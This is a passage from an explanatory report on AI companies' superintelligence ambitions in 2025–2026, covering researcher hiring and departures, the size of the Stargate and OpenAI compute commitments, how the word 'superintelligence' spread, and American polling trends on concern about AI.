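Edgar Perez, who trains companies to use AI, told Paoli in July 2025 that people with that much money might stay for a year or two and then start their own companies. Yu left to start his own in August 2026, after about 14 months, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). He considered his new work crucial to humanity's future but did not describe it. By the time he left, his team had released a reasoning model called Muse Spark and models that generate images and video.

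The Decoder (2025) reported that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, who were not among the eleven, each left the lab after less than a month. Zhao reportedly threatened to leave too, and Meta gave him the title of chief scientist, though Stone said Zhao had been a leader of the lab from the start. Gizmodo cited a count of at least eight early departures from the superintelligence team, but some of those people had worked at Meta for years before the hiring contest began.

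Pang moved to OpenAI after about seven months at Meta, according to Geo News' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. His package reportedly depended on meeting specific milestones, so he probably collected far less than $200 million (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple*). Tulloch left in September 2026, having delayed his departure until Meta launched its new family of models and its Muse assistant (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*).

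Meta was still hiring in August 2026, when it recruited Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, who had since returned to OpenAI, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). But a year of record pay had not put Meta in the lead. In July 2026, Kan and colleagues wrote that the frontier increasingly felt like a "two horse race" between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The computing plans

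The companies planned to spend far more on computing than they offered in pay, but they had paid out a much smaller share of the computing money. Reports often conflated money that a company had announced it wanted to spend, money it had signed contracts to spend, and money it had spent.

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced Stargate, a new company that would build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) said the company "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. The headline of S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) described only the smaller figure as a commitment. At the White House that day, with Altman present, President Trump presented the larger figure as definite,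 saying Stargate "will invest $500 billion at least", as Just Security recorded.

OpenAI and SoftBank justified Stargate mostly by pointing to jobs, American leadership and national security. They mentioned AGI once and never mentioned superintelligence, so a reader could easily have read about the $500 billion without connecting it to a plan to surpass human intelligence.

In August, Altman predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, according to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025). His prediction did not commit the company to any spending.

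In September, five new sites brought Stargate's planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts and its planned investment to more than $400 billion over the next three years, Fortune (2025) reported. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Oracle, one of the partners, said the first campus, in Abilene, Texas, was already running. Most of the $400 billion was still to be spent.

That same month, Altman wrote in *Abundant Intelligence* that he wanted OpenAI to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new computing infrastructure every week, though he expected this to take years. Such a factory could match Stargate's entire pipeline in seven weeks. Altman gave no price and said he would discuss financing later. At Stargate's cost of nearly $60 billion a gigawatt, a year's output would cost about $3 trillion.

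Sam Altman justified OpenAI's building plans by their possible benefits. With 10 gigawatts, he wrote, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and nobody would want to choose between them. In the headline of *Sam Altman’s AI empire will devour as much power as New York*, Roytburg (2025) instead emphasized the plans' electricity use, comparing it to that of New York City and San Diego combined and quoting experts who called this "scary".

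In November 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout* (2025). OpenAI had already made deals with chipmakers including Nvidia and AMD, and had agreed to pay Oracle $30 billion a year for computing services. The $1.4 trillion figure is firmer than the "trillions" of August because contracts backed at least part of it. But OpenAI had not spent the money, and commitments may depend on conditions or be renegotiated.

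OpenAI, then ten years old, planned to spend $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years. Split evenly among the roughly 130 million households in the United States, that would be about $10,800 per household, or around $1,350 a year.

In early 2026, OpenAI began telling investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion in total compute spending by 2030. Futurism described this as well under half of the original $1.4 trillion commitment, but that commitment covered eight years from November 2025, ending in late 2033. If OpenAI had planned to spend the $1.4 trillion evenly, it would have spent about $875 billion in the first five years, so the cut would be closer to a third. If it had planned to spend most of the money towards the end, there may have been little or no cut. The household share of the new target is about $4,600.

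By July 2026 OpenAI's tone had clearly changed, though it was less clear that its totals had. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the objective was "not to build the most infrastructure" but to have the right capacity when there was credible demand for it. She wrote that technical and commercial milestones helped determine when projects went ahead, and gave no total. The post's title echoed that of Altman's, but she was plainly trying to reassure readers that OpenAI would not build more than it could use.

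Meta expected to spend $60 billion to $65 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and by late July its forecast for the year's spending was $66 billion to $72 billion. In August 2026, MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* described a plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States on developing superintelligence over three years, through 2028. That averages over $200 billion a year, about three times the 2025 forecast. The July 2025 forecast is much closer to a record of actual spending, because more than half the year had passed when Meta gave it to investors. Meta could draw on large profits from its advertising business, whereas OpenAI was losing money and depended heavily on investors and partners.

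### How the sums might have affected the public

A company's claim that it is building superintelligence is harder to dismiss as marketing when the company is spending billions of dollars on the attempt. The money could therefore have made such claims more alarming to people who already thought superintelligence was dangerous, and more exciting to people who wanted it. An announced plan is weaker evidence of seriousness than money spent, but few people who heard the "$500 billion" figure given at the White House would have known whether the money had been spent or only planned.

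Large sums do not always suggest that a company will succeed. Vineet Agrawal, who invests in health-technology start-ups, called Meta's hiring "desperate" and argued that a company with a winning vision would not need to rely on money. Companies can also want more compute for ordinary commercial reasons. Altman called compute "the literal key to increasing revenue", and much of it would run products that people already used.

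The money could also have made people resentful. Whether or not they believe in superintelligence, someone who earns $50,000 a year may be angry that a researcher could get $100 million for building technology that might take their job. The Star's *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, a New York Times article from early 2026, contrasted AI with the California gold rush, which at least gave ordinary people the illusion that they could take part. Starting an AI company takes expertise and a lot of money, and most people encounter AI as something imposed on them.

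The article also cited a survey by the communications firm Edelman in which two-thirds of low-income Americans, and nearly half of those with high incomes, expected generative AI to leave "people like me" behind. This fits the idea that people resent concentrated wealth, but respondents could expect to be left behind without having heard of any of the pay packages. The resentment also began earlier. In a 2024 survey of San Francisco Bay Area voters, three-quarters already said that the leading technology companies had too much power and influence.

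Other people may have concluded that AI was a financial bubble. When Altman announced the $1.4 trillion, OpenAI expected to end 2025 earning revenue at a rate of just over $20 billion a year. Spread evenly, the commitments would cost almost nine times that much each year. Altman said revenue would reach hundreds of billions by 2030. He had also told The Verge that "someone is going to lose a phenomenal amount of money" on AI, but he expected others to gain even more.

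In January 2026, Senator Warren's office (2026) drew attention to OpenAI's losses of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 and to its "complex and often circular partnerships". In a circular deal, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, which can make demand look stronger than it is. The office also accused OpenAI of asking the federal government to "backstop" its commitments. Altman had said in November that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres.

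People who believe AI is a bubble would probably be less afraid of superintelligence, because they would expect the companies to run out of money before building it. They might still worry about their savings or a bailout. People can also believe in a bubble and fear superintelligence, since investors in a bubble can lose their money and leave behind technology that works, as many did in the British railway boom of the 1840s.

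William Quinn, a historian of financial bubbles, told the New York Times, "I can't really remember a boom with such active hostility to it." He thought AI was notable, and perhaps unique, for the public's lack of enthusiasm. His remark is evidence that this boom is unusual, but it doesn't show that the spending caused the hostility. People can dislike the building plans for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, inequality or a crash, such as rising electricity prices and opposition to local data centres.

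The polls in the New York Times article do not separate these reactions. In a YouGov survey, more than a third of respondents were concerned that AI would end human life on Earth, but the result does not show whether the companies' spending influenced them. A pollster could find out by telling half of a sample that a company plans to build superintelligence and the other half that it plans to spend $500 billion doing so. Both groups would answer the same questions about whether the company will succeed, whether its wealth is fair and whether it will go bankrupt. If the money mainly makes the goal seem serious, the second group should be more likely to expect success. If it mainly suggests a bubble, the second group should be more likely to expect bankruptcy, and might be less worried about superintelligence than the first.

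## How widely the word superintelligence spread

The spread of the word "superintelligence" is one sign of whether the companies' talk reached ordinary people. The available counts don't support some people's claim that the companies brought it into everyday vocabulary in 2025. Use of the word in books and news was growing years earlier, and journalists were still explaining it to their readers in December 2026.

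### Before 2025

Google's Ngram Viewer charts how often a word appears each year in a large collection of scanned books, as a share of all words. Nerlich looked up "superintelligence" in October 2024 and found that it stayed at the bottom of the chart until about 2014, when Bostrom published his book, and then rose sharply. *Superintelligence, WTF* (2025), a blog post written a few days after Zuckerberg's letter on personal superintelligence, reports the same turning point.

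Some of that rise probably comes from citations of Bostrom's title, since each one adds to the count. The Ngram Viewer also counts the word regardless of its meaning. One of the earlier books mentioned in the blog post, on the simple rules people use to make decisions, has an index entry for "Laplace's superintelligence", an imaginary being that knows where every particle in the universe is and can therefore calculate the future.

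Nerlich tracked the word's use in news through Nexis, a large archive of press articles. Its use rose a little around 2014 and then almost vertically from around 2022, which she thought probably had to do with ChatGPT. If she is right, OpenAI pushed the word into the news by releasing a popular product, and only later published its posts about superintelligence. The press had linked the word to danger long before then. A 1981 article predicted a debate over extremely intelligent machines, which some people would see as "a threat to our species' survival".

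Web searches show whether people were curious enough about the word to look it up, which books and news articles don't. Google Trends reports searches for a term as a share of all searches in a given place and period, with the highest point set to 100, rather than the number of searches. On this measure, Nerlich found that the biggest peak came in 2020, when a comedy film called *Superintelligence* was released. Most of those people were presumably looking for the film. Searches had not reached that level again by October 2024, although OpenAI's leaders had by then been writing about superintelligence for more than a year and a half.

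### The announcements of 2025

The obvious test is to compare use of the word in the weeks after company announcements with its use in the weeks after advocates' books and letters. On 10 June 2025, Altman published "The Gentle Singularity" and the press reported Meta's plans for a superintelligence group. Zuckerberg's memo followed on 30 June. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September, and on 22 October the Future of Life Institute released an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

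Dated counts of searches or news stories for those weeks have not turned up, so it is unclear whether the companies or the advocates caused the larger peak. Google and Nexis hold the data, and someone with access to both could make the comparison fairly quickly. But the results would be hard to interpret, for three reasons:

- The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't contain the word, and the American subtitle says "superhuman AI". People who heard about the book would probably search for its title or authors, so a count of "superintelligence" would understate its reach.
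- Every article that names Meta Superintelligence Labs adds to the count, even if it is entirely about pay.
- Altman's essay and the first reports about Meta's group came out on the same day, so a peak that week could be due to either.

The search figures that do exist for 2025 are much weaker evidence. Exploding Topics, a commercial site that looks for rising search terms, has a page titled *Ai superintelligence*. A copy from September 2025 lists 2,900 searches for "AI superintelligence", presumably per month, and growth of more than 99-fold, so the phrase started from about 30 searches or fewer. Even 2,900 is very few for a word that was supposedly in wide use. The site first flagged the phrase on 20 March 2025, almost three months before Altman's essay, so at least some of the growth may have begun before the announcements.

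Gemini, Google's AI assistant, ranked first on Google's list of the top trending searches worldwide in 2025, which Search Engine Journal published. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek ranked sixth. People were looking up AI products they could use, and "superintelligence" wasn't in the top ten.

Counts of "AI" are easier to find than counts of "superintelligence", but they are a poor substitute. *Earnings calls citing 'AI' surge in 2025 as 'uncertainty' mentions fade* (Estrada, 2025) reported that "AI" was the most-used term on large American companies' earnings calls that year. The financial data firm FactSet found the term on 306 calls between mid-September and early December. These calls are for investors, and an executive who mentions AI on one is usually talking about software the company sells or uses, not superintelligence.

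Headlines from the summer of 2025 roughly indicate how familiar editors thought the word was. A business magazine whose readers follow technology put it in quotation marks in the headline *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025). In August, the online publication The Free Press ran a symposium, quoted in *Superintelligence, WTF*, called "Mark Zuckerberg Says ‘Superintelligence’ Is Imminent. What Is It?" Meta clearly got journalists to discuss the word, but the symposium's title suggests that its editors expected readers not to know it.

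### The year-end word lists

At the end of 2025, writers at MIT Technology Review chose 14 AI terms that had dominated the year. *From superintelligence to slop*, Communicate Online's article on the list, puts "superintelligence" first, though the order may not be a ranking. The article's summary of the entry describes superintelligence as a "loosely defined, heavily hyped" form of AI "pursued by Big Tech", and mentions doubts about whether it was feasible, but not extinction. This is some evidence that people who write about technology had come to associate the word more with the companies' plans than with the advocates' warnings.

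Being on the list is not evidence that "superintelligence" is in everyday use, because the list also includes "hyperscalers", "distillation" and "GEO" (writing web pages so that chatbots will cite them), which few people outside the industry use.

Dictionaries follow ordinary speech more closely, and several chose words connected with AI that year. Merriam-Webster's word of the year was "slop", meaning low-quality AI content (Furman, 2025). The blogger Reda Lemeden noted that Collins recognised "vibe coding", writing software by telling an AI what you want, and that Cambridge extended "parasocial" to cover people's attachments to chatbots. Fortune (2025) reported that Dictionary.com chose "6-7", slang with no agreed meaning.

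None of these dictionaries picked "superintelligence", which dates from 1822. Old words could still qualify, as "slop" and "parasocial" did because people had begun using them in a new way.

*Words to Watch March 2026* (2026), from Australia's Macquarie Dictionary, describes a "raft of new terms" that had grown up around negative attitudes to AI, including "nudify", "AI psychosis" and "digital asbestos". Like "slop", most of these words describe harm that people think existing products are already doing. This suggests, though only weakly, that much of the public's unease was about the AI they encountered and had little to do with the companies' ambitions or the advocates' warnings. The evidence is weak because people who fear a machine smarter than humans don't need a new word to say so.

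### The president's renaming

The best-documented rise in searches for superintelligence since 2020 followed an announcement by President Trump. On 22 September 2026, Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that Trump wanted official documents to use that name. A week later, Trump signed an order to that effect, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Cawley (2026) found in *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* that American searches for "super intelligence" had tripled by 13 October, with little interest in the rest of the world.

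Six weeks later, the word was still far behind "artificial intelligence" in Google searches. Charles (2026), in *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*, reported that Harry Enten, CNN's chief data analyst, compared a month of searches and found that people in all 50 states looked up "artificial intelligence" more often than "super intelligence". This is compatible with the earlier finding, because searches can triple from a low base and still be few. Enten's comparison may even understate the gap, since many people would simply type "AI". Some of those who searched for "super intelligence" were probably looking for news about the order, much as people in 2020 were looking for a film.

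The companies may have influenced Trump's choice of words. Lawler (2026), *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, appears to be "leading the charge" for the new name and has started calling data centres "super intelligence factories". Zuckerberg had been using the word for over a year. The companies' vocabulary may therefore have reached some Americans through the president, though the word lost its meaning when he applied it to AI in general. Some company representatives told Lawler that their firms generally supported the new name and planned to say "SI" when dealing with the president and the federal government. Others did not expect it to catch on beyond those settings.

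The order also makes any count after September 2026 much harder to interpret. An article that contains "super intelligence" may now be about a White House competition for children, one of the initiatives described in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the order has also caused problems for the bureau's survey of how businesses use AI, which goes to 200,000 firms every two weeks. Trump has said that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, will soon make the term mandatory. If that applies to company filings, the term could appear in thousands of documents whose writers would not otherwise have used it.

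In the order, "super intelligence" is two words, while Bostrom, Altman and Zuckerberg write it as one, so a researcher could count the two forms separately. This would only partly separate the two uses, because journalists mix the spellings. Giella's headline, for example, uses one word for Trump's renaming.

The new name also has to compete with one that has lasted 70 years. Tewari (2026), in *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb*, pointed out that "artificial intelligence" has its own professional societies, journals and conferences. The public seems to prefer the older term. In a YouGov poll from the week of the order, which Lawler cited, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

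### Knowing the word and fearing the machine

The YouGov poll asked which name people liked, which they could answer without having heard "super intelligence" before. A better test would be to ask people whether they know the word and what they think it means before defining it for them. No such survey from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. The Future of Life Institute reported that a 2025 survey was, to its knowledge, the first large public survey of American attitudes to developing AGI and superintelligence. If so, there may be no earlier figures to compare with later ones, and a good survey now could show how many people know the word but not when they learned it.

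Surveys about AI in general are only a rough guide. A Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked American adults how much they felt they knew about AI, and the answers barely moved during the year when the companies were making their boldest announcements:

| How much people felt they knew about AI | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 12% | 14% |
| A good amount | 35% | 31% |
| Just some | 34% | 34% |
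| Hardly anything | 17% | 19% |

Even if the companies had been teaching the public a new vocabulary, the bottom row would not necessarily have shrunk, because the question measures confidence as well as knowledge. People who hear more about a complicated subject sometimes realise how little they understand it.

The Pew Research Center asked how much people had heard about AI, which is closer to a measure of exposure. In 2022, a third of adults under 30 said they had heard or read a lot about it, and in a later survey 62% did. Among adults with postgraduate degrees, 60% had heard a lot, compared with 38% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Awareness of "superintelligence", a technical word for a hypothetical kind of AI, is probably even more uneven. Someone could also have heard a lot about AI, about chatbots and homework for example, without encountering the word.

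In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans what type of technology first came to mind when they thought about AI, and 8% gave answers that *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) grouped under robots and science fiction. This suggests that most people didn't think first of futuristic machines. It doesn't show that people hadn't heard of superintelligence, because a question about types of technology was unlikely to bring it up.

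People can worry about superintelligence without knowing the word. In a September 2026 CNN/SSRS poll, which Charles cited, 88% of Americans said they were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans. That is a fair everyday description of superintelligence, and far fewer people were likely to use the word themselves. A low count of "superintelligence" therefore cannot show that the companies' message failed to reach people, because they may have remembered the idea but not the word.

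People can also use the word without fear. Lawler described the new label as an attempt to evoke the technology's promise without the "negative baggage" that "AI" had picked up. Trump and Huang apparently believed that "super intelligence" would sound better than "AI" to a worried public. Enten thought it would sound worse, because Americans are afraid of AI that surpasses human intelligence and the new name reminds them of it.

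## Repeated opinion surveys before and after mid-2025

Most surveys that asked Americans the same question in the first half of 2025 and again a year later found them more negative about AI the second time. This change could mean that the companies' mid-2025 announcements alarmed people, but the largest rise in concern came in 2023. Fear of human extinction also hardly changed between June 2025 and April 2026, though it is the attitude that talk of superintelligence seems most likely to affect.

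### The four main series

Comparable polling on AI over many years is rare, as Our World in Data has noted. Four American series cover this period best. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives six years of results from the Pew Research Center's question about concern and excitement. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports an annual survey run with Bentley University. The Quinnipiac University Poll has tracked views on AI's harm and good since April 2025, and YouGov (2023) was asking about human extinction by April 2023.

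| Series | Question | Before 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park (Pew) | Does "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" make you feel "more concerned than excited"? | 37% (1–7 Nov 2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024) | 50% (9–15 June, 5,023 adults) | 52% (22–28 June, 3,488 adults) |
| Gallup (with Bentley) | Does AI do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both? (share choosing more harm) | 40% (May 2023, 5,458 adults) | 31% (probably May) | 39% (4–11 May, 3,270 adults) |
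| YouGov | How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? (very or somewhat) | 46% (3 April 2023, 20,810 adults), 43% (20 Nov 2023, 1,989 adults), 36% (27 Nov–3 Dec 2024, 1,110 adults) | 37% (March), 43% (27–30 June, 1,112 adults) | 45% (31 March–2 April, 1,099 adults) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | "When it comes to your day-to-day life", will AI do more good than harm or more harm than good? (share choosing more harm) | – | 44% (published 16 April) | 55% (19–23 March, 1,397 adults), 53% (published 30 Sept) |

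The levels differ a lot between surveys, partly because the surveys offer different answer choices. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is available, as it is in the Pew and Gallup surveys but not in Quinnipiac's. All five surveys still found more negative than positive views.

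Roser left out YouGov's polls and all others that use opt-in panels, which anyone can sign up to. He cited an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. This is a good reason to distrust the percentages in YouGov's polls. Its trends are more reliable, because a bias that stays the same from one poll to the next doesn't affect the difference between them.

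Roser also noted that Pew's ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. Nearly all of that change had happened by 2023, when 52% were more concerned and 10% more excited. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large shift.

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose 14 points between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, the biggest change between consecutive waves in any of the four series. ChatGPT was new then, and the open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction both appeared in 2023. OpenAI had already stated its ambitions, but the nine-figure pay offers and trillion-dollar building plans were still two years away. About half of Americans were therefore more concerned than excited before those offers and plans could have affected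 public opinion.

### Which surveys came before the June announcements

The announcements ran from Altman's essay on 10 June 2025 to Zuckerberg's memo on 30 June and public letter on 30 July, so a survey labelled "2025" could have been conducted before or after them.

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports on interviews held from 9 to 15 June, beginning the day before Altman's essay and ending two weeks before Zuckerberg's memo. Some respondents could have heard the news, but the survey is effectively a "before" measurement. A year later the share was two points higher, a difference that chance alone could produce with samples of this size.

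Quinnipiac published its 2025 figures in April, so they are also a baseline. Gallup ran its survey in May in 2023 and 2026, and if it did the same in 2025, its 31% figure for that year also predates the essay. Quinnipiac's figure then rose by 11 points and Gallup's by eight.

These two rises are the best evidence that something after mid-2025 made Americans more negative about AI, but they are poor evidence of what it was. Quinnipiac's next wave came nine months after Altman's essay, and Gallup's came eleven months after. In between, Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, OpenAI announced $1.4 trillion of commitments, Amodei wrote about attacks that might kill millions, and many people started using AI at work.

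In the Quinnipiac surveys, the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points, while the share expecting more good fell by only four, from 38% to 34%. The share giving no opinion fell by seven points, from 18% to 11%. Quinnipiac surveyed different people each time, so nobody can trace individual changes of mind, but the simplest reading is that many Americans who had no view of AI formed a negative one.

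Only YouGov asked its question both shortly before and shortly after the first announcements. YouGov (2025) found that concern about extinction went from 37% in March to 43% in a poll of 27 to 30 June. This is the result that someone who blames the companies would most like to cite, and it has three weaknesses:

- Each poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly four points. The margin on the difference between two such polls is larger, about 5.7 points (four times the square root of two), so a six-point rise only just exceeds it.
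- Amodei's warning about white-collar jobs also fell between the two polls, so an industry warning could have caused the rise as easily as a statement of ambition.
- Opinion was already souring. The share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative was 34% in December 2024, 40% in March, 41% in April and 47% in June. More than half of that increase came before either Amodei's warning or Altman's essay.

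The last poll also ended on the day of Zuckerberg's memo, so it can't have measured much of the reaction to Meta's hiring.

### Why the series disagree about 2025

Headline survey results in 2025 differed on whether concern about AI was rising, falling or flat. YouGov reported a rise. Gallup (2025) reported that the share saying AI does more harm than good had fallen nine points since 2023, while Pew's figure for concern had barely changed in two years. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, described the evidence on how sentiment was changing as mixed.

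The polls disagree partly because they cover different periods. YouGov compared June 2025 with March, while Gallup compared 2025 with 2023. Concern on YouGov's question had fallen from 46% in April 2023 to 37% in March 2025, the same nine-point drop that Gallup found. The two series are therefore consistent with alarm fading after 2023 and then returning. Gallup might have recorded the start of that return if it had waited until late June.

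The share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2025. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, and excitement had fallen sharply by 2023 and did not recover. Someone whose worry eased a little after 2023 could therefore still have been more concerned than excited. Pew's total also hides opposite shifts among different age groups and parties.

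People may also interpret the same survey question differently without knowing it. On 30 October 2025, Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* put a standard survey question to 500 American adults and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about. Half agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and 20% disagreed. But the answers from people who had thought of their own daily use were almost the opposite of those from people who had thought of society. Questions about "your day-to-day life" and questions about the human race presumably bring different things to mind, and opinion on one can change without opinion on the other changing.

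At least one series moved the other way after mid-2025. Just Capital's *Wave 2 AI Report* (2026) found that the share of the public expecting AI to be a net positive for society within five years rose from 58% in autumn 2025 to 66% in January 2026. This is hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's finding two months later that only 34% expected more good than harm in their own lives. The five-year horizon may explain some of the gap. Just Capital, which studies corporate behaviour, also presents its polling as a guide for companies that want to earn trust in AI, and a survey on that theme might make respondents more hopeful. Its two waves cover only a few months, so they deserve less weight than the longer series.

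### Extinction and distrust after June 2025

In the nine months after June 2025, Zuckerberg published his letter, stories of very large pay packages circulated, and an advocates' book with extinction in its title became a best-seller. YouGov (2026) then repeated the extinction question and got 45%, up two points from June 2025 and down one from April 2023. The share expecting AI to be bad for society was 46%, down one point from June 2025.

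More specific worries were just as stable. These are the shares of Americans who told YouGov they were "very concerned" about each:

| Worry | June 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 63% | 63% |
| Dependency on technology | 50% | 49% |
| Loss of human creativity and drive | 49% | 50% |
| Less face-to-face contact | 46% | 47% |

Polls of this size could have missed a real rise of a few points in fear of extinction, but probably not a large one. The lack of a detected rise counts equally against the companies' ambitions and the advocates' book as causes of growing fear in the second half of 2025.

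People answering the extinction question can say they are "concerned" because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible even if unlikely. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the wording probably biased the results but accepted that YouGov was a reputable pollster.

YouGov's first poll in 2023 asked about extinction straight after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have primed people to worry. YouGov took such complaints seriously. A week later, it asked 1,000 people again without that question, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and let people call it impossible. The result was again 46%. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (both 66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

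But only 43% in the same poll were concerned about humanity ending from any cause. It makes no sense to worry more about extinction by AI than about extinction in general, so naming a cause seems to raise the share of people who report concern. That makes the level of concern unreliable, though it shouldn't affect the trend over time much.

Wording can produce much larger figures. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents in September were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", compared with YouGov's 45% from the spring. Some of the difference may be real, since the Quinnipiac poll followed warnings about rogue AI agents. But "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end", so more people can be expected to worry about it.

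Distrust of the people building AI rose more clearly than fear of extinction. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of respondents who said the people or organisations leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026, while the share who said they did stayed at 5%. This is the closest that any repeated question in these surveys comes to measuring how people feel about the AI companies, and the 10-point rise would fit with people disliking what they heard of the companies' plans, wealth or warnings. Quinnipiac asked more directly in September 2026, when 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but it gave no earlier figure for comparison. In Gallup's survey, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly slipped from 31% to 27%, after rising by 10 points over the previous two years. That question covers every business that uses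 AI, so it is less informative about feelings towards OpenAI or Meta.

### Young adults

The group that moved most was the young, and they had started before the announcements. These are the figures for Americans aged 18 to 29:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (McClain and Park) | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| More harm than good (Gallup) | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

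Pew found that concern among young people rose by eight points in both the year before June 2025 and the year after. Gallup found rises of nine and then 11 points. If the announcements had been the main cause, concern should have risen much more in the second year than in the first.

Among people aged 50 to 64, the share more concerned than excited fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, which partly offset the rise among younger people and is why Pew's total looks so flat. The companies' statements were equally available to people of 25 and 55, so anyone who attributes the rise to those statements alone also has to explain why only the younger group became more worried.

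### Liberals and conservatives

The political split is even harder to explain by a message that reached everyone. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives.

Answers to Pew's question show a similar reversal between the parties. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that the share of Democrats more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. The Republican share fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%. In Roser's figures for June 2026, the shares were 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans. The Republican share therefore went from 13 points above the Democratic share to seven points below it in three years.

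President Trump is clearly part of the explanation. He launched Stargate at the White House in January 2025 and later gave AI a grander name, and people often form their views on unfamiliar subjects based on politicians they like or dislike. But he can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats' concern had already risen 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president.

Another possibility is that people's reactions to the companies' ambitions depend on what they think of the companies and their leaders. Republicans remain the group most willing to trust businesses with AI, at 35% in Gallup's 2026 survey, down from 41% a year earlier. Hearing that Meta is building superintelligence may make a conservative think of American success and a liberal think of a billionaire with friends in the White House. If so, the companies' ambitions did alarm people, but mostly liberals. The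 YouGov figures are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it, because they cover only two dates and can't show whether liberals' fear grew before or after mid-2025.

Democrats and Republicans also differ more in how strongly they worry about AI than in whether they worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

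A study by Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological research, found that politics had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. The study measured 16 worries, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems, so a partisan gap on extinction could easily go undetected in the total.

### Britain and the rest of the world

Worry was also growing in Britain, which suggests that Trump's presidency doesn't fully explain the trend. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in September 2026, after a week of warnings about the technology's risks. YouGov seems to have thought people might be reacting to those warnings rather than to promises of superintelligence. But the rise must have begun before that week, so the warnings can't have caused all of it.

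*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. People in these countries could read Altman's essay and Zuckerberg's letter online, but most probably didn't, and the American press covered the companies far more closely than newspapers in most of those countries would have. Still, the finding suggests that hearing about powerful AI doesn't frighten people everywhere, and that much of the American reaction depends on something particular to the United States.

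### Jobs, data centres, children and faster AI

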